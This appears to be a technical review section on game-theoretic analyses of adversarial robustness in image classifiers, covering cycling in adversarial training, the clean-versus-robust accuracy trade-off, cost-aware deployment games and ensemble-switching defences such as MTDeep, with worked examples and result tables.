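Adversarial training resembles a game in which two players take turns, each choosing the best response to the other's last move. Balcan and colleagues prove that this process does not always reach the equilibrium. If the defender puts a positive weight on a non-robust feature, the attacker pushes the feature's mean to zero or below. The defender's best response is then a zero or negative weight, and a negative weight makes the attacker push the feature back up.

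An invented example with two features shows the cycle. Their means are 0.3y and 0.1y, and ε is 0.2, so only the first feature is robust. If λ = 1 and the features hardly vary around their means, the defender's best weights equal the means after the attack. The table shows inputs with y = +1; for y = −1, the shifts and means change sign. The last column gives the weighted sum after the attacker responds to the new weights. If it is negative, the classifier picks the wrong label.

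| Round | Attacker's shifts | Means after attack | Defender's weights | Sum under next attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.1 | −0.02 |
| 2 | −0.2, +0.2 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.3 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1, −0.1 | −0.02 |
| Equilibrium | −0.2, −0.1 | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 0.01 |

Round 3 repeats round 1, so the cycle never ends. Each new classifier is correct under the attack it was trained on but wrong under the next one. The starting classifier withstands its first attack only because the example has a single non-robust feature, and with ten it would fail too.

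At the equilibrium, the attacker uses only half of the budget on the second feature. This brings the feature's mean to zero, so the defender gains nothing from giving it a positive or negative weight. Using the whole budget would make the mean negative, and the defender could then benefit from a negative weight.

The defender can avoid the cycle by planning for the attacker's response instead of reacting to the last attack. For a linear classifier the best attack has a formula: shift each feature by ε in the direction that works against its weight. Balcan and colleagues put this formula directly into the loss, which becomes

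$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w^{\top}x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. They call this optimal adversarial training. Each unit of weight on feature i adds at most |μᵢ| to the average score of a correct answer and costs ε, so it can only be worthwhile if |μᵢ| is greater than ε. They prove that this method, too, puts zero weight on every non-robust feature.

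### What happened in the experiments

The first test used artificial data with one robust feature that had the correct sign 70% of the time and about 2,000 non-robust features with a mean of 0.01y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Each non-robust feature alone had the correct sign 84% of the time, more often than the robust feature. The perturbation budget was 0.02. After the attacker and classifier took turns for 50 rounds, the classifier had 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Optimal adversarial training gave 70% for both. Because the classifiers are linear, Balcan and colleagues could calculate each input's exact distance from the decision boundary, so a weak attack cannot have inflated the robust accuracy figures.

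The second test was to tell handwritten 0s from 1s with a budget of 64/255. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with optimal adversarial training and about 20% when the players took turns. Taking turns also changed the weights almost three times as much from round to round. At a budget of 96/255, the robust accuracies were around 50% and 0%, respectively, and at 128/255 both were 0%.

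The cycle looks less serious for standard adversarial training, which normally computes a new attack for every gradient step. In the main digit test, the defender took five gradient steps in each round before the attacker responded. When Balcan and colleagues reduced this to one step, the setting closest to standard adversarial training, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. The robust accuracy of taking turns fell by about 10 points with two steps and by almost 20 with three.

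In the artificial data, the equilibrium classifier gives up all 30 points of clean accuracy that the non-robust features could have added. If attackers alter fewer than 30% of inputs, always using those features would give higher expected accuracy. The equilibrium classifier also gives no weight to a feature whose mean is even slightly below ε, however much that feature would help on clean inputs.

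### Do these results carry over to deep networks?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AT-Field*, object that such game-theoretic results rest on strong assumptions that do not hold in deep networks, where features are not independent and the best attack has no simple formula. They think this is one reason methods derived from game theory perform worse than methods developed by experiment. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge one such assumption in their own proofs, that both players find their exact best response in every round.

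Xu and colleagues propose a different game, in which the players are the training images and each image's payoff depends on the loss of its batch. The network can represent two images similarly even when their labels differ, so lowering the loss on one raises it on the other. If the two are in different batches, training may alternate between fitting one and fitting the other. This is more likely with adversarial examples, because the attack makes an image resemble another class. Their method finds the clean images most similar to the adversarial examples, adds them to the same batch, and gives them a tenth of the total weight in the loss.

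On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 reached 83.07% clean accuracy and 48.58% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.25% and 48.33% for TDAT, the method they started from. The improvement is too small to give their theory much support. Their objection to the linear game still stands, because nobody can identify which of a deep network's features have means below ε.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Researchers disagree about whether the conflict is also unavoidable for photographs. Wang and colleagues cite Ilyas and others, who attribute the conflict to features that help classify ordinary pictures but change under small alterations, as the weak features do in the artificial data.

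*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) makes the best-known opposing argument. As Wang, Ye and colleagues summarise it, pictures of different classes in common data sets usually lie more than 2ε apart. An attacker then cannot move two pictures with different labels to the same point, so some classifier must be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on these pictures. On this view, current training methods cause the trade-off.

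But a gap between the pictures in a data set doesn't prove that such a classifier exists for new pictures. The artificial data with 10,000 weak features is a counterexample. Two inputs drawn from it will almost certainly differ by more than 2ε = 0.12 in at least one weak feature, because each has a standard deviation of 1. Any sample of realistic size would therefore pass the separation test, yet the theorem would still limit a classifier with 99% clean accuracy to 19% robust accuracy. Even if a perfect classifier for photographs exists, training may not find it.

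A third position is that robustness conflicts with simplicity. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, attribute this view to Preetum Nakkiran, who studied a problem in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust and suggested that a more complex classifier could be both. They also describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as a limit on linear classifiers, although the theorem covers all classifiers.

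Morris and colleagues let the defender choose any classifier. They compare the Bayes classifier, which always gives the more probable label and so has the highest possible clean accuracy, with the classifier that has the highest robust accuracy for a budget ε. Each classifier divides the input space into two regions, one per label. Their "geometric accuracy" is the Hausdorff distance between the two classifiers' corresponding regions, which is the greatest distance from any point in one region to the nearest point in the other, measured within a bounded part of the space. They prove that this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth. The proof assumes that the data has a continuous density and that the more probable label changes clearly at the boundary.

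Test accuracy can fall sharply even when the distance between regions is small, because the loss depends on how many inputs lie in between. For example, the best classifier that uses only the 10,000 weak features predicts "+1" whenever their average is above zero. Moving that threshold to 0.06 shifts the boundary by only 0.06 in the ℓ∞ norm, but almost every input labeled +1 has an average below 0.06, so the new classifier would misclassify nearly half of all inputs.

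The bound also gives little information about training on real pictures. For smooth boundaries, Morris and colleagues hope that roughly 1/ε^d training examples would be enough, where d is the number of features, but their proof needs up to 1/ε^(3d). A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so with ε = 8/255 even the smaller number has more than 4,600 digits.

Measurements on real networks suggest that at least part of today's gap is avoidable. Wang and colleagues note that extra unlabelled pictures allow better combinations of clean and robust accuracy, whereas the limit in the artificial data would remain even with unlimited data. The leading CIFAR-10 networks have also improved in both accuracies since 2020, which shows that the earlier networks had not reached any fundamental limit. But no robust network has closed the gap. Bunzel found that all 186 robust models in his comparison had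 lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

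## Whether to deploy the robust model when only some inputs are attacked

If a robust network is less accurate on clean inputs than a standard one, a developer who could train either has to decide which to deploy. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, object that most research ignores the costs of attacks and defences and assumes that an attacker alters either every input or none. They propose the advanced adversarial classification game, in which each side acts only when its expected benefit exceeds the cost.

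### The players and the four accuracies

The defender chooses which model classifies the inputs, and the attacker chooses an attack or leaves the inputs alone. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The attacker controls only part of the traffic, which caps the share of inputs it can alter. For an email filter, the cap might be the share of messages that spammers send. The general game allows any number of models and attacks, but Samsinger and colleagues solve the smallest version, with one ordinary model, one robust model and one attack.

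The defender receives a reward for each correct label, a penalty for each wrong one, and a deduction for running the model. The attacker receives a reward for each successful attack, may receive a penalty for each failed one, and receives a deduction for making each adversarial example. With these payoffs, the game is not zero-sum.

Write acc₁ and rob₁ for the ordinary model's accuracy on clean and attacked inputs, and acc₂ and rob₂ for the robust model's. Samsinger and colleagues assume that

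$$\text{acc}_1 > \text{acc}_2 > \text{rob}_2 > \text{rob}_1$$

The middle inequality means only that attacks reduce accuracy. The outer two make the choice difficult, because the ordinary model is more accurate on clean inputs and the robust model is more accurate under attack. If one model were more accurate in both cases, it would label more inputs correctly at every attack share. It would then be dominant, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the attacker does, provided both models cost the same to run.

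### The break-even attack share

At an attack share q, a model's expected accuracy is (1 − q)·acc + q·rob. Choosing the robust model gives up acc₁ − acc₂ on the clean inputs and gains rob₂ − rob₁ on the attacked ones. The two models are equally good when

$$(1-q)(\text{acc}_1-\text{acc}_2) = q\,(\text{rob}_2-\text{rob}_1)$$

and solving for q gives the break-even share:

$$q^* = \frac{\text{acc}_1-\text{acc}_2}{(\text{acc}_1-\text{acc}_2)+(\text{rob}_2-\text{rob}_1)}$$

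Suppose the ordinary model has 95% clean and 0% robust accuracy, and the robust model has 85% and 55%. Then the two models are equally accurate when the share of attacked inputs is q* = 10/(10 + 55), or about 15%. If attackers alter 10% of inputs, the ordinary model is right 85.5% of the time and the robust one 82%. At 30%, the figures are 66.5% and 76%.

Samsinger and colleagues apply the formula to published CIFAR-10 results. For a well-known adversarially trained network from 2017, the break-even share is about 17%. They also examine a faster method from 2019 that reuses each batch of pictures m times during training. The ordinary model is best up to an attack share of about 10%, the network with m = 2 from there to about 30%, and the network with m = 8 above that. The versions with m = 4 and m = 10 are never the best choice.

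Robust networks have improved since then. If the best ordinary classifiers of any design have no robust accuracy, the RobustBench leaders break even with them when about 7% of inputs are attacked on CIFAR-10 and about 17% on ImageNet.

The formula is sensitive to its inputs. If the example's 55% accuracy under attack came from a weak attack and the true figure is 45%, the break-even share rises from 15% to 18%. Running costs can also raise the share, since some defences classify each input many times. If the robust model's extra cost per input equals 3% of the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer, the share rises from 15% to 20%.

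The most important assumption is that every mistake harms the defender equally, and Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge that this is open to question. If a mistake on an attacked input is ten times as harmful as one on a clean input, the 55-point gain counts ten times as much and the break-even share drops to 1.8%.

### When attacks cost money

Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, g the attacker's gain from a success, f the penalty for a failure, and c the cost of making the adversarial example. Attacking pays if

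$$p\,g-(1-p)\,f-c>0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{c+f}{g+f}$$

The fraction on the right is the attacker's threshold. In the example, an attack always succeeds against the ordinary model and succeeds 45% of the time against the robust one. If both models cost the same to run, the best responses that Samsinger and colleagues derive lead to these equilibria:

| Attacker's threshold | Cap below 15.4% | Cap above 15.4% |
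|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Attacker always attacks, defender uses ordinary model | Attacker always attacks, defender uses robust model |
| Between 45% and 100% | Attacker always attacks, defender uses ordinary model | Both players randomise |
| Above 100% | Attacker never attacks, defender uses ordinary model | Attacker never attacks, defender uses ordinary model |

Both players randomise when attacks are profitable against the ordinary model but not against the robust one. Suppose a successful attack is worth $100, a failure carries no penalty, and each attack costs $56, so the threshold is a 56% success rate. The attacker controls half of the inputs. If the defender always ran the robust model, the attacker would give up. The defender would then prefer the ordinary model, and the attacks would resume. At equilibrium, the defender uses the ordinary model 20% of the time, so attacks succeed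 exactly 56% of the time. The attacker alters 31% of the inputs it controls, or 15.4% of all inputs, which is the break-even share. Samsinger and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium under these conditions.

Raising the cost of an attack to $67 would leave the attack share at 15.4%, but the defender would use the ordinary model 40% of the time instead of 20%. By contrast, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Game for NextG Signal Classification* (2022) reports that in a similar game about radio signals, costlier attacks reduce both the probability of attack and the level of defence. In that game, the defender sets the level on a continuous scale, and a lower level is optimal only if attacks are rarer.

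Samsinger and colleagues doubt that mixed equilibria matter much in practice. These equilibria are unstable, because a small change in one player's probabilities makes a pure strategy the other's best response. Attackers are also rarely punished, and a successful attack usually brings in far more than it costs, so the threshold is close to zero and a rational attacker always attacks. The decision then depends on the cap, and they advise against defending a classifier if the cap is at or below the break-even share.

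The cap can be much higher than the share of inputs a defender currently sees attacked. A defender who always ran the robust model would see no attacks from the attacker who pays $56. If the defender switched to the ordinary model because attacks seemed rare, that attacker would attack half of the inputs.

### Estimating the mix by self-play

Samsinger and colleagues note that in practice neither player knows the cap. In *Playing to Learn Better*, Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020) try to estimate the mix of clean and hostile inputs by having a program play the game repeatedly against a simulated attacker. Their game is Bayesian because the defender doesn't know whether a query is clean or how heavily an attacker has altered it.

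They tested the idea on Yelp reviews, which a network labels as positive or negative. The attacker replaces up to three characters in a review, choosing the ones that most influence the network's label. The defender has three networks: an ordinary one, one hardened by further training on reviews with a single replaced character, and one hardened on reviews with two. The more hardened a network is, the more it costs to use.

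In each round of self-play, the defender picks a network, and the simulated attacker sends ten queries of one kind. The program explores sequences of up to 20 moves and records the payoffs. After each such trial, it updates the defender's estimate of how likely each kind of query is. The update uses either fictitious play, which counts how often each kind of query followed each choice of network, or Bayes' rule. The defender then favours networks that do well against the estimated mix. Over ten runs with randomly chosen mixes, the estimate came within 5% of the true mix after about six trials.

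This is less useful for a live system than it sounds. Both update rules require knowing which kind of query the attacker sent, and the simulated attacker drew its queries from the true mix. An operator of a real service knows neither the kind of query nor the true mix. Someone would first have to do the hard work of identifying which queries in a sample of real traffic were attacks.

The experiment also contains almost no conflict between the two accuracies:

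| Network | Clean reviews | One character replaced | Two replaced | Three replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.92% | 86.84% | 77.06% | 68.14% |
| Hardened on one | 94.26% | 88.00% | 79.22% | 70.56% |
| Hardened on two | 94.00% | 87.82% | 81.52% | 75.02% |

Both hardened networks beat the ordinary one in every column, so the ordering that Samsinger and colleagues assume doesn't hold. The only reason to run the ordinary network is that it is cheaper. When 98% of queries were clean, the defender in the experiment used it for 44% or 58% of queries, depending on how the program searched for good moves. Mixing the networks was somewhat less accurate than always using the one hardened on two characters, but it gave the defender a higher payoff because it saved on costs. When almost all reviews had three replaced characters, one version of the method was 72.22% accurate, almost three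 points below the most hardened network on its own.

### What the attacker gains by knowing the choice

Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024), in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, extended the 2021 game to any number of actions and to attackers with different levels of knowledge about the system. They set its parameters using 300 measured combinations of accuracy, robustness and required computation. Some attacks that need little computation and that researchers had dismissed, including those with only a few optimisation steps, were worthwhile for some attackers. They concluded that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about its infrastructure.

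Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the value of one such secret, whether the defender's model is defended. They study transfer attacks. The attacker cannot inspect the defender's model, called the target, so it builds adversarial examples against its own network, called a surrogate, and hopes they also work on the target. The attacker chooses whether to use a defended surrogate, and the defender chooses whether to use a defended target. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate.

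They ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the usual budgets, using 18 models as surrogates and 163 as targets. The defended models came from RobustBench. On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate matched the target. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, for instance, the VNI-FGSM attack raised the error rate by 3.4 points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.2 points with a defended one. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer against transfer attacks than they are.

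The ImageNet error rates under VNI-FGSM, averaged over the targets, were as follows:

| Attack | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.22% | 28.34% |
| Built on an undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Built on a defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

This game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. If the defender always uses a defended model, the attacker does best with a defended surrogate. The undefended model makes fewer mistakes against that attack, so the defender would switch to it. The attacker would then switch to an undefended surrogate, and the defender would go back to the defended model. In the mixed equilibrium, the defender uses the undefended model 21.53% of the time and the attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time, which gives an error rate of 36.07%.

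To represent an attacker who knows which model is deployed, Fenaux and colleagues use a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to one model. The defender picks the defended model, the attacker targets it, and the error rate is 36.41%. This is 0.34 points higher than in the original game, or 17 of the 5,000 pictures tested. Revealing the choice raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and data set, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, revealing the choice added 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. The defender's use of the undefended ImageNet model also fell to 11.73%.

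These losses come from having to settle on one model. As with the coin toss between two networks, the defender could publish the 21.53% without loss if each draw stayed secret. So the results are a stronger argument against announcing a fixed choice than against transparency in general.

Fenaux and colleagues also assume that the attacker alters every picture. If some pictures are clean, the best choice depends on the share that is attacked. On ImageNet, with attacks from an undefended surrogate, the defender should always run the undefended model if that share is below about 13%. Above that threshold, the 21.53% mix is still right.

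The change is larger on CIFAR-10. When the attacker uses VNI-FGSM on every picture, both players choose defended models, and the defender gains nothing by keeping its choice secret. But against a defended surrogate, the defended target's error rate is only slightly lower than the undefended target's (29.47% versus 29.82%), and on clean pictures it is 6.3 points higher. If attackers alter only 10% of the pictures, the defender does best to use the undefended model about 20% of the time, for an overall error rate of 12.9%. Announcing either model would raise that to about 14%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by about one point.

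Fenaux and colleagues expect larger gains from mixing several dissimilar defences. MTDeep, a defence that switches among many networks, uses a similar idea.

### What is known about real attack shares

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the share of a deployed classifier's inputs that attackers alter, so the following figures are assumptions. Samsinger and colleagues illustrate their game with a cap of 45% but say that a realistic one could be as low as 1%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) also uses 1% to imitate real traffic when testing a method for detecting attacks.

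The closest thing to a measurement of how often inputs are attacked comes from a deployed detector of phishing web pages. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reports that researchers who examined it found small traces of adversarial inputs, none of them made with a published attack method. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found that attacks on machine learning happen but are less common than other security incidents. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics staged some of the best-known "real-world" cases without malicious aim, which makes those cases weaker evidence than they seem.

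Low counts of adversarial examples may partly reflect companies' inability to recognise them. In interviews for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

The kind of attack matters as much as how many inputs are attacked. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with industry, could not identify a single real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for network intrusion and describes simple alterations, made without knowledge of the model, as the more practical threat. An ordinary model may withstand many of these. If such an attack left the ordinary model in the earlier example with 60%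 accuracy and the robust one with 75%, the break-even share would be 40% instead of 15%.

If about 1% of inputs are actually attacked, whichever model is running, the ordinary model in that example is the better choice even against the strongest attack, unless a mistake on an attacked input does at least 18 times as much harm as a mistake on a clean one. That is hard to imagine for a photo-sorting app but may well be true for a system that approves payments.

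## MTDeep: switching between networks for honest and hostile users

A single network gives attackers a fixed target to study. In software security, a moving target defence constantly switches between several systems that do the same job, so an attack prepared for one often reaches another. MTDeep (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applies this idea to image classifiers by drawing a network at random from an ensemble for each picture. Because the draw can also send an honest user's picture to a less accurate network, the game includes honest users.

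### Two types of user

The defender chooses the probability of drawing each network. The other player is a user, who may be honest or hostile. An honest user can only submit an unaltered picture, and both players' payoff is the drawn network's clean accuracy. A hostile user picks from a list of attacks, one built against each network. The hostile user's payoff is the drawn network's error rate under that attack, and the defender's is its accuracy.

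The game is Bayesian because the defender doesn't know which type of user sent a picture, and assigns probability α to the user being hostile. It is also a Stackelberg game, with the defender as leader. A hostile user can probe the service long enough to learn how likely the defender is to use each network, but can't know which one will handle a particular picture.

The first test used MNIST handwritten digits and three types of network: a convolutional network (CNN), a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN). The attacks used the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table combines the two payoff matrices and shows the defender's payoffs in per cent. An honest user receives the same payoff as the defender, and a hostile user receives 100 minus the defender's payoff.

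| Network | Honest user | Attack built on CNN | Attack built on MLP | Attack built on HRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1 | 11.63 | 47.54 | 74.65 |
| MLP | 98.3 | 36.37 | 1.96 | 38.10 |
| HRNN | 98.7 | 35.72 | 24.08 | 9.65 |

Each attack does most damage to the network it was built on, and this is what gives switching its value.

### The optimisation problem

Let xₙ be the probability of drawing network n, cₙ its clean accuracy and aₙᵤ its accuracy under attack u. The defender solves

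$$\max_{x,s,v}\;(1-\alpha)\sum_n c_n x_n+\alpha\sum_n\sum_u a_{n,u}\,x_n s_u$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_n x_n=1,\quad x_n\ge 0,\quad \sum_u s_u=1,\quad s_u\in\{0,1\},$$

$$0\;\le\; v-\sum_n(100-a_{n,u})\,x_n\;\le\;(1-s_u)M\quad\text{for every attack } u$$

Here sᵤ is 1 for the attack that the hostile user picks and 0 for the others, v is that user's payoff, and M is a very large number. The left-hand inequality in the last line means that no attack on the list has an error rate above v. For the chosen attack, the right-hand side is zero, so its error rate must equal v. Together, the two inequalities ensure that the hostile user picks the most damaging attack. Sengupta and colleagues took this method from earlier work on security games.

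They describe the game as non-zero-sum, because honest users share the defender's payoff. But on attacked pictures the hostile user gains exactly what the defender loses, so a simpler linear programme has the same solution:

$$\max_{x,t}\;(1-\alpha)\sum_n c_n x_n+\alpha\, t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_n a_{n,u}\,x_n\ge t\ \text{ for every attack } u$$

The number t is the ensemble's accuracy under the worst attack on the list. The objective is therefore a weighted sum of clean and robust accuracy, except that t covers only the listed attacks. If every user, honest or hostile, sends the same number of pictures, α is the share of pictures that are attacks. Sengupta and colleagues also describe α as the relative importance of the two types of user, which makes it a trade-off weight.

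### A worked example

Suppose there are two networks, A and B, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Network | Honest user | Attack built on A | Attack built on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 10 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 20 |

If the defender draws A with probability x, clean accuracy is 80 + 19x percent. Accuracy is 70 − 60x under the attack built on A and 20 + 40x under the attack built on B. The two attacks leave the same accuracy, 40%, when x = ½.

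If x is above one half, the hostile user does best with the attack built on A, and the defender's expected accuracy is

$$(1-\alpha)(80+19x)+\alpha(70-60x)$$

As x grows, this changes at a rate of 19(1 − α) − 60α, or 19 − 79α. The rate is positive while α is below 19/79, about 24%, so the defender should always use A. Above 24% the rate is negative, and the defender should lower x to one half but no further. Below one half, the hostile user would switch to the attack built on B, and drawing B more often would then reduce accuracy for both types of user.

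| Share of hostile users (α) | Always A | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 84.6% |
| 19/79 (about 24%) | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 64.8% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 40.0% |

The half-and-half mix behaves like a robust model with 89.5% clean and 40% robust accuracy. It breaks even with network A when α is 24%, so the best strategy switches from network A to the mix at that point and doesn't change again. A defender who is sure that α lies between 30% and 60% therefore needs no better estimate.

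### Differential immunity

Switching is useful only if an attack that fools one network fails against another. Sengupta and colleagues call this property differential immunity and measure it with

$$\delta=\min_u\frac{H_u-L_u+1}{H_u+1}$$

Here Hᵤ and Lᵤ are the highest and lowest error rates, in per cent, that attack u causes among the networks, and δ is the smallest value of the fraction across all attacks. In the worked example, the attack built on A causes error rates of 90% and 30%, which gives 61/91, or 0.67. The attack built on B causes 40% and 80%, which gives 41/81, or 0.51, so δ is 0.51. If every attack caused a 90% error rate in both networks, δ would be about 0.01.

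The MNIST ensemble has a differential immunity (δ) of only 0.29, although its three networks are quite different types. This value comes from the attack built on the CNN, which also fools the other two networks about 64% of the time. Sengupta and colleagues left open how to train ensembles with high differential immunity. They cite earlier research in which networks trained on separate parts of the data were still vulnerable to the same attacks.

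δ is a rough guide to the value of switching. It ignores every network between the most and least affected, and because it takes the minimum over all attacks, a nearly harmless attack can determine it.

### How the mix changes with α

On MNIST, when all users are hostile (α = 1), MTDeep draws the CNN 27.4% of the time, the MLP 6.1% and the HRNN 66.5%. Its accuracy is then about 29% under each of the three attacks. The best single network, the CNN, is 11.6% accurate under the attack built on it, and drawing the three networks with equal probability guarantees an accuracy of 24.5%. On clean images, the MTDeep mix is 98.8% accurate, 0.3 points below the CNN.

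Honest users lose so little from switching that it is worthwhile even when attacks are rare. With the payoffs in the MNIST table, the defender should use only the CNN when α is below about 1.6%, mix the CNN and the HRNN when α is between about 1.6% and 6%, and mix all three networks when α is higher.

On ImageNet, Sengupta and colleagues used six well-known networks and universal perturbations, which are single patterns that can be added to any picture. Each pattern was built against one network and changes no colour value by more than 10 out of 255. The table again gives the defender's payoffs. The clean accuracies are much higher than RobustBench's ImageNet figures, probably because here a picture counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five.

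| Network | Honest user | Attack on VGG-F | On CaffeNet | On GoogLeNet | On VGG-16 | On VGG-19 | On ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 92.9 | 6.3 | 28.2 | 51.6 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 52.6 |
| CaffeNet | 83.6 | 26.0 | 6.7 | 52.3 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 52.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 93.3 | 53.8 | 56.2 | 21.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 | 54.5 |
| VGG-16 | 92.5 | 36.6 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 21.7 | 26.9 | 36.6 |
| VGG-19 | 92.5 | 36.0 | 42.8 | 46.4 | 26.5 | 22.2 | 42.0 |
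| ResNet-152 | 95.5 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 16.0 |

The last row of the next table is the mix that Sengupta and colleagues report for α = 1. The other rows come from solving the linear programme with their payoffs.

| α | Mix | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under worst listed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5.4% | ResNet-152 only | 95.5% | 16.0% |
| 5.4% to 8% | Half ResNet-152, half GoogLeNet | 94.4% | 35.3% |
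| 8% to 39% | 36% ResNet-152, 35% GoogLeNet, 29% VGG-F | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 100% | 40% VGG-19, 24% GoogLeNet, 19% ResNet-152, 17% CaffeNet | 91.7% | 41.9% |

Gaining the first 24 points of robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points, and gaining the last two lowers it by more than another 1.5. VGG-F gets a large share of the third mix, although it is less accurate under its own attack than any other network is under its own. It still labels just over half of the pictures correctly under the attacks built on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, while those two networks label only 16.0% and 21.1% correctly under their own attacks. The defender also picks VGG-F rarely enough that the attack built on it does no more damage than the other two attacks.

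These gains start from a low base. An ensemble that gets 42% of attacked ImageNet pictures right, or 29% of attacked digits, is still wrong most of the time. FGSM is also a weak attack, so a stronger one would probably lower the MNIST figures. Sengupta and colleagues present MTDeep as an addition to other defences, and they tested it on three MNIST networks that had already undergone adversarial training with FGSM. The hostile user could choose between FGSM and a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner:

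| Network | FGSM on CNN | FGSM on MLP | FGSM on HRNN | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 94.2 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 80.0 |
| MLP | 96.0 | 87.0 | 63.2 | 90.0 |
| HRNN | 95.9 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 60.0 |

The MTDeep paper reports an error rate of about 24% for MTDeep and 20% for the CNN alone. MTDeep's error rate can't be higher, since the defender can always use only the CNN. Solving the game with the figures in the table gives an error rate of 16%, with the CNN drawn 60% of the time and the MLP 40%. Drawing all three networks equally often gives about 23%, so the reported 24% may belong to that strategy. The four-point gain over the CNN is still weak evidence, because the Carlini–Wagner column is based on 20 pictures.

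### Mixing whole defences

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) extended the matrix from networks to whole defences. The defender can use adversarially trained networks, spiking networks, or a defence that randomly distorts each image before classifying it. The defender can also let several defences vote. The attacker can target one defence, or target two at once with a new attack called MAGE, which combines their gradients.

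Each entry in the matrix is the accuracy of one defence, or one voting group, under one attack. With R for the matrix and λ for the defender's probabilities, the programme is

$$\max_{\lambda,\,r}\; r\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda R\ge (r,\dots,r)$$

so the defender maximises its accuracy under the worst attack, as in MTDeep at α = 1. Mixing has something to work with here, because on average only about 22% of the adversarial examples built against one defence fooled another.

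Rathbun and colleagues represent honest users with an "attack" that leaves the picture unchanged, rather than with α. This gives the matrix a column for clean accuracy. They need it because some versions of the ensemble can flag a picture as adversarial instead of labeling it when the vote has no clear winner. Without this column, such an ensemble could flag everything and score 100% under attack while being useless to honest users.

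This treats clean accuracy very differently from a weighted sum. The programme raises only the lowest column, so it gives up clean accuracy freely until that becomes the lowest. An ensemble that must always answer is normally more accurate on clean pictures than on attacked ones, so the extra column has no effect. Once the ensemble can flag pictures, the column can matter, and on CIFAR-10 the two accuracies ended up almost equal:

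| Data set | Best single defence, robust | Mix without flagging, clean / robust | Mix with flagging, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 96.2% / 63% | 82.9% / 82.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 11% | 72.6% / 24.5% | 67.3% / 57.4% |

Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025) published an extended version under the same title. They added a much stronger defence, a Wide ResNet adversarially trained with extra images from a generative model. Alone, it had 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They built the matrix from 800 images per attack and tested the mix on 200 others. With flagging, the mix's robust accuracy was 18 points higher than the Wide ResNet's, and its clean accuracy was 7.2 points lower. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose by 27 points and clean accuracy fell by about 8.

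Much of this gain seems to come from flagging. Mahmood and colleagues also report the plain average of clean and robust accuracy, equivalent to setting α to one half. On Tiny ImageNet, the Wide ResNet alone scores 47.25%, the best mix without flagging 49.30%, and the best mix with flagging 56.60%. A flagging ensemble's robust accuracy counts the attacked pictures it flags as well as those it labels correctly. None of the defences used for comparison could flag pictures, so the results don't show how well a single network would do with that option.

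### Weak and strong attackers

*Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers* (Quadri, 2024) uses the same kind of programme but replaces the honest and hostile users with a weak attacker and a strong one that runs more steps of PGD. The defender has two versions of a network, one with ordinary training and one retrained on adversarial examples, and assigns a prior probability to each type of attacker.

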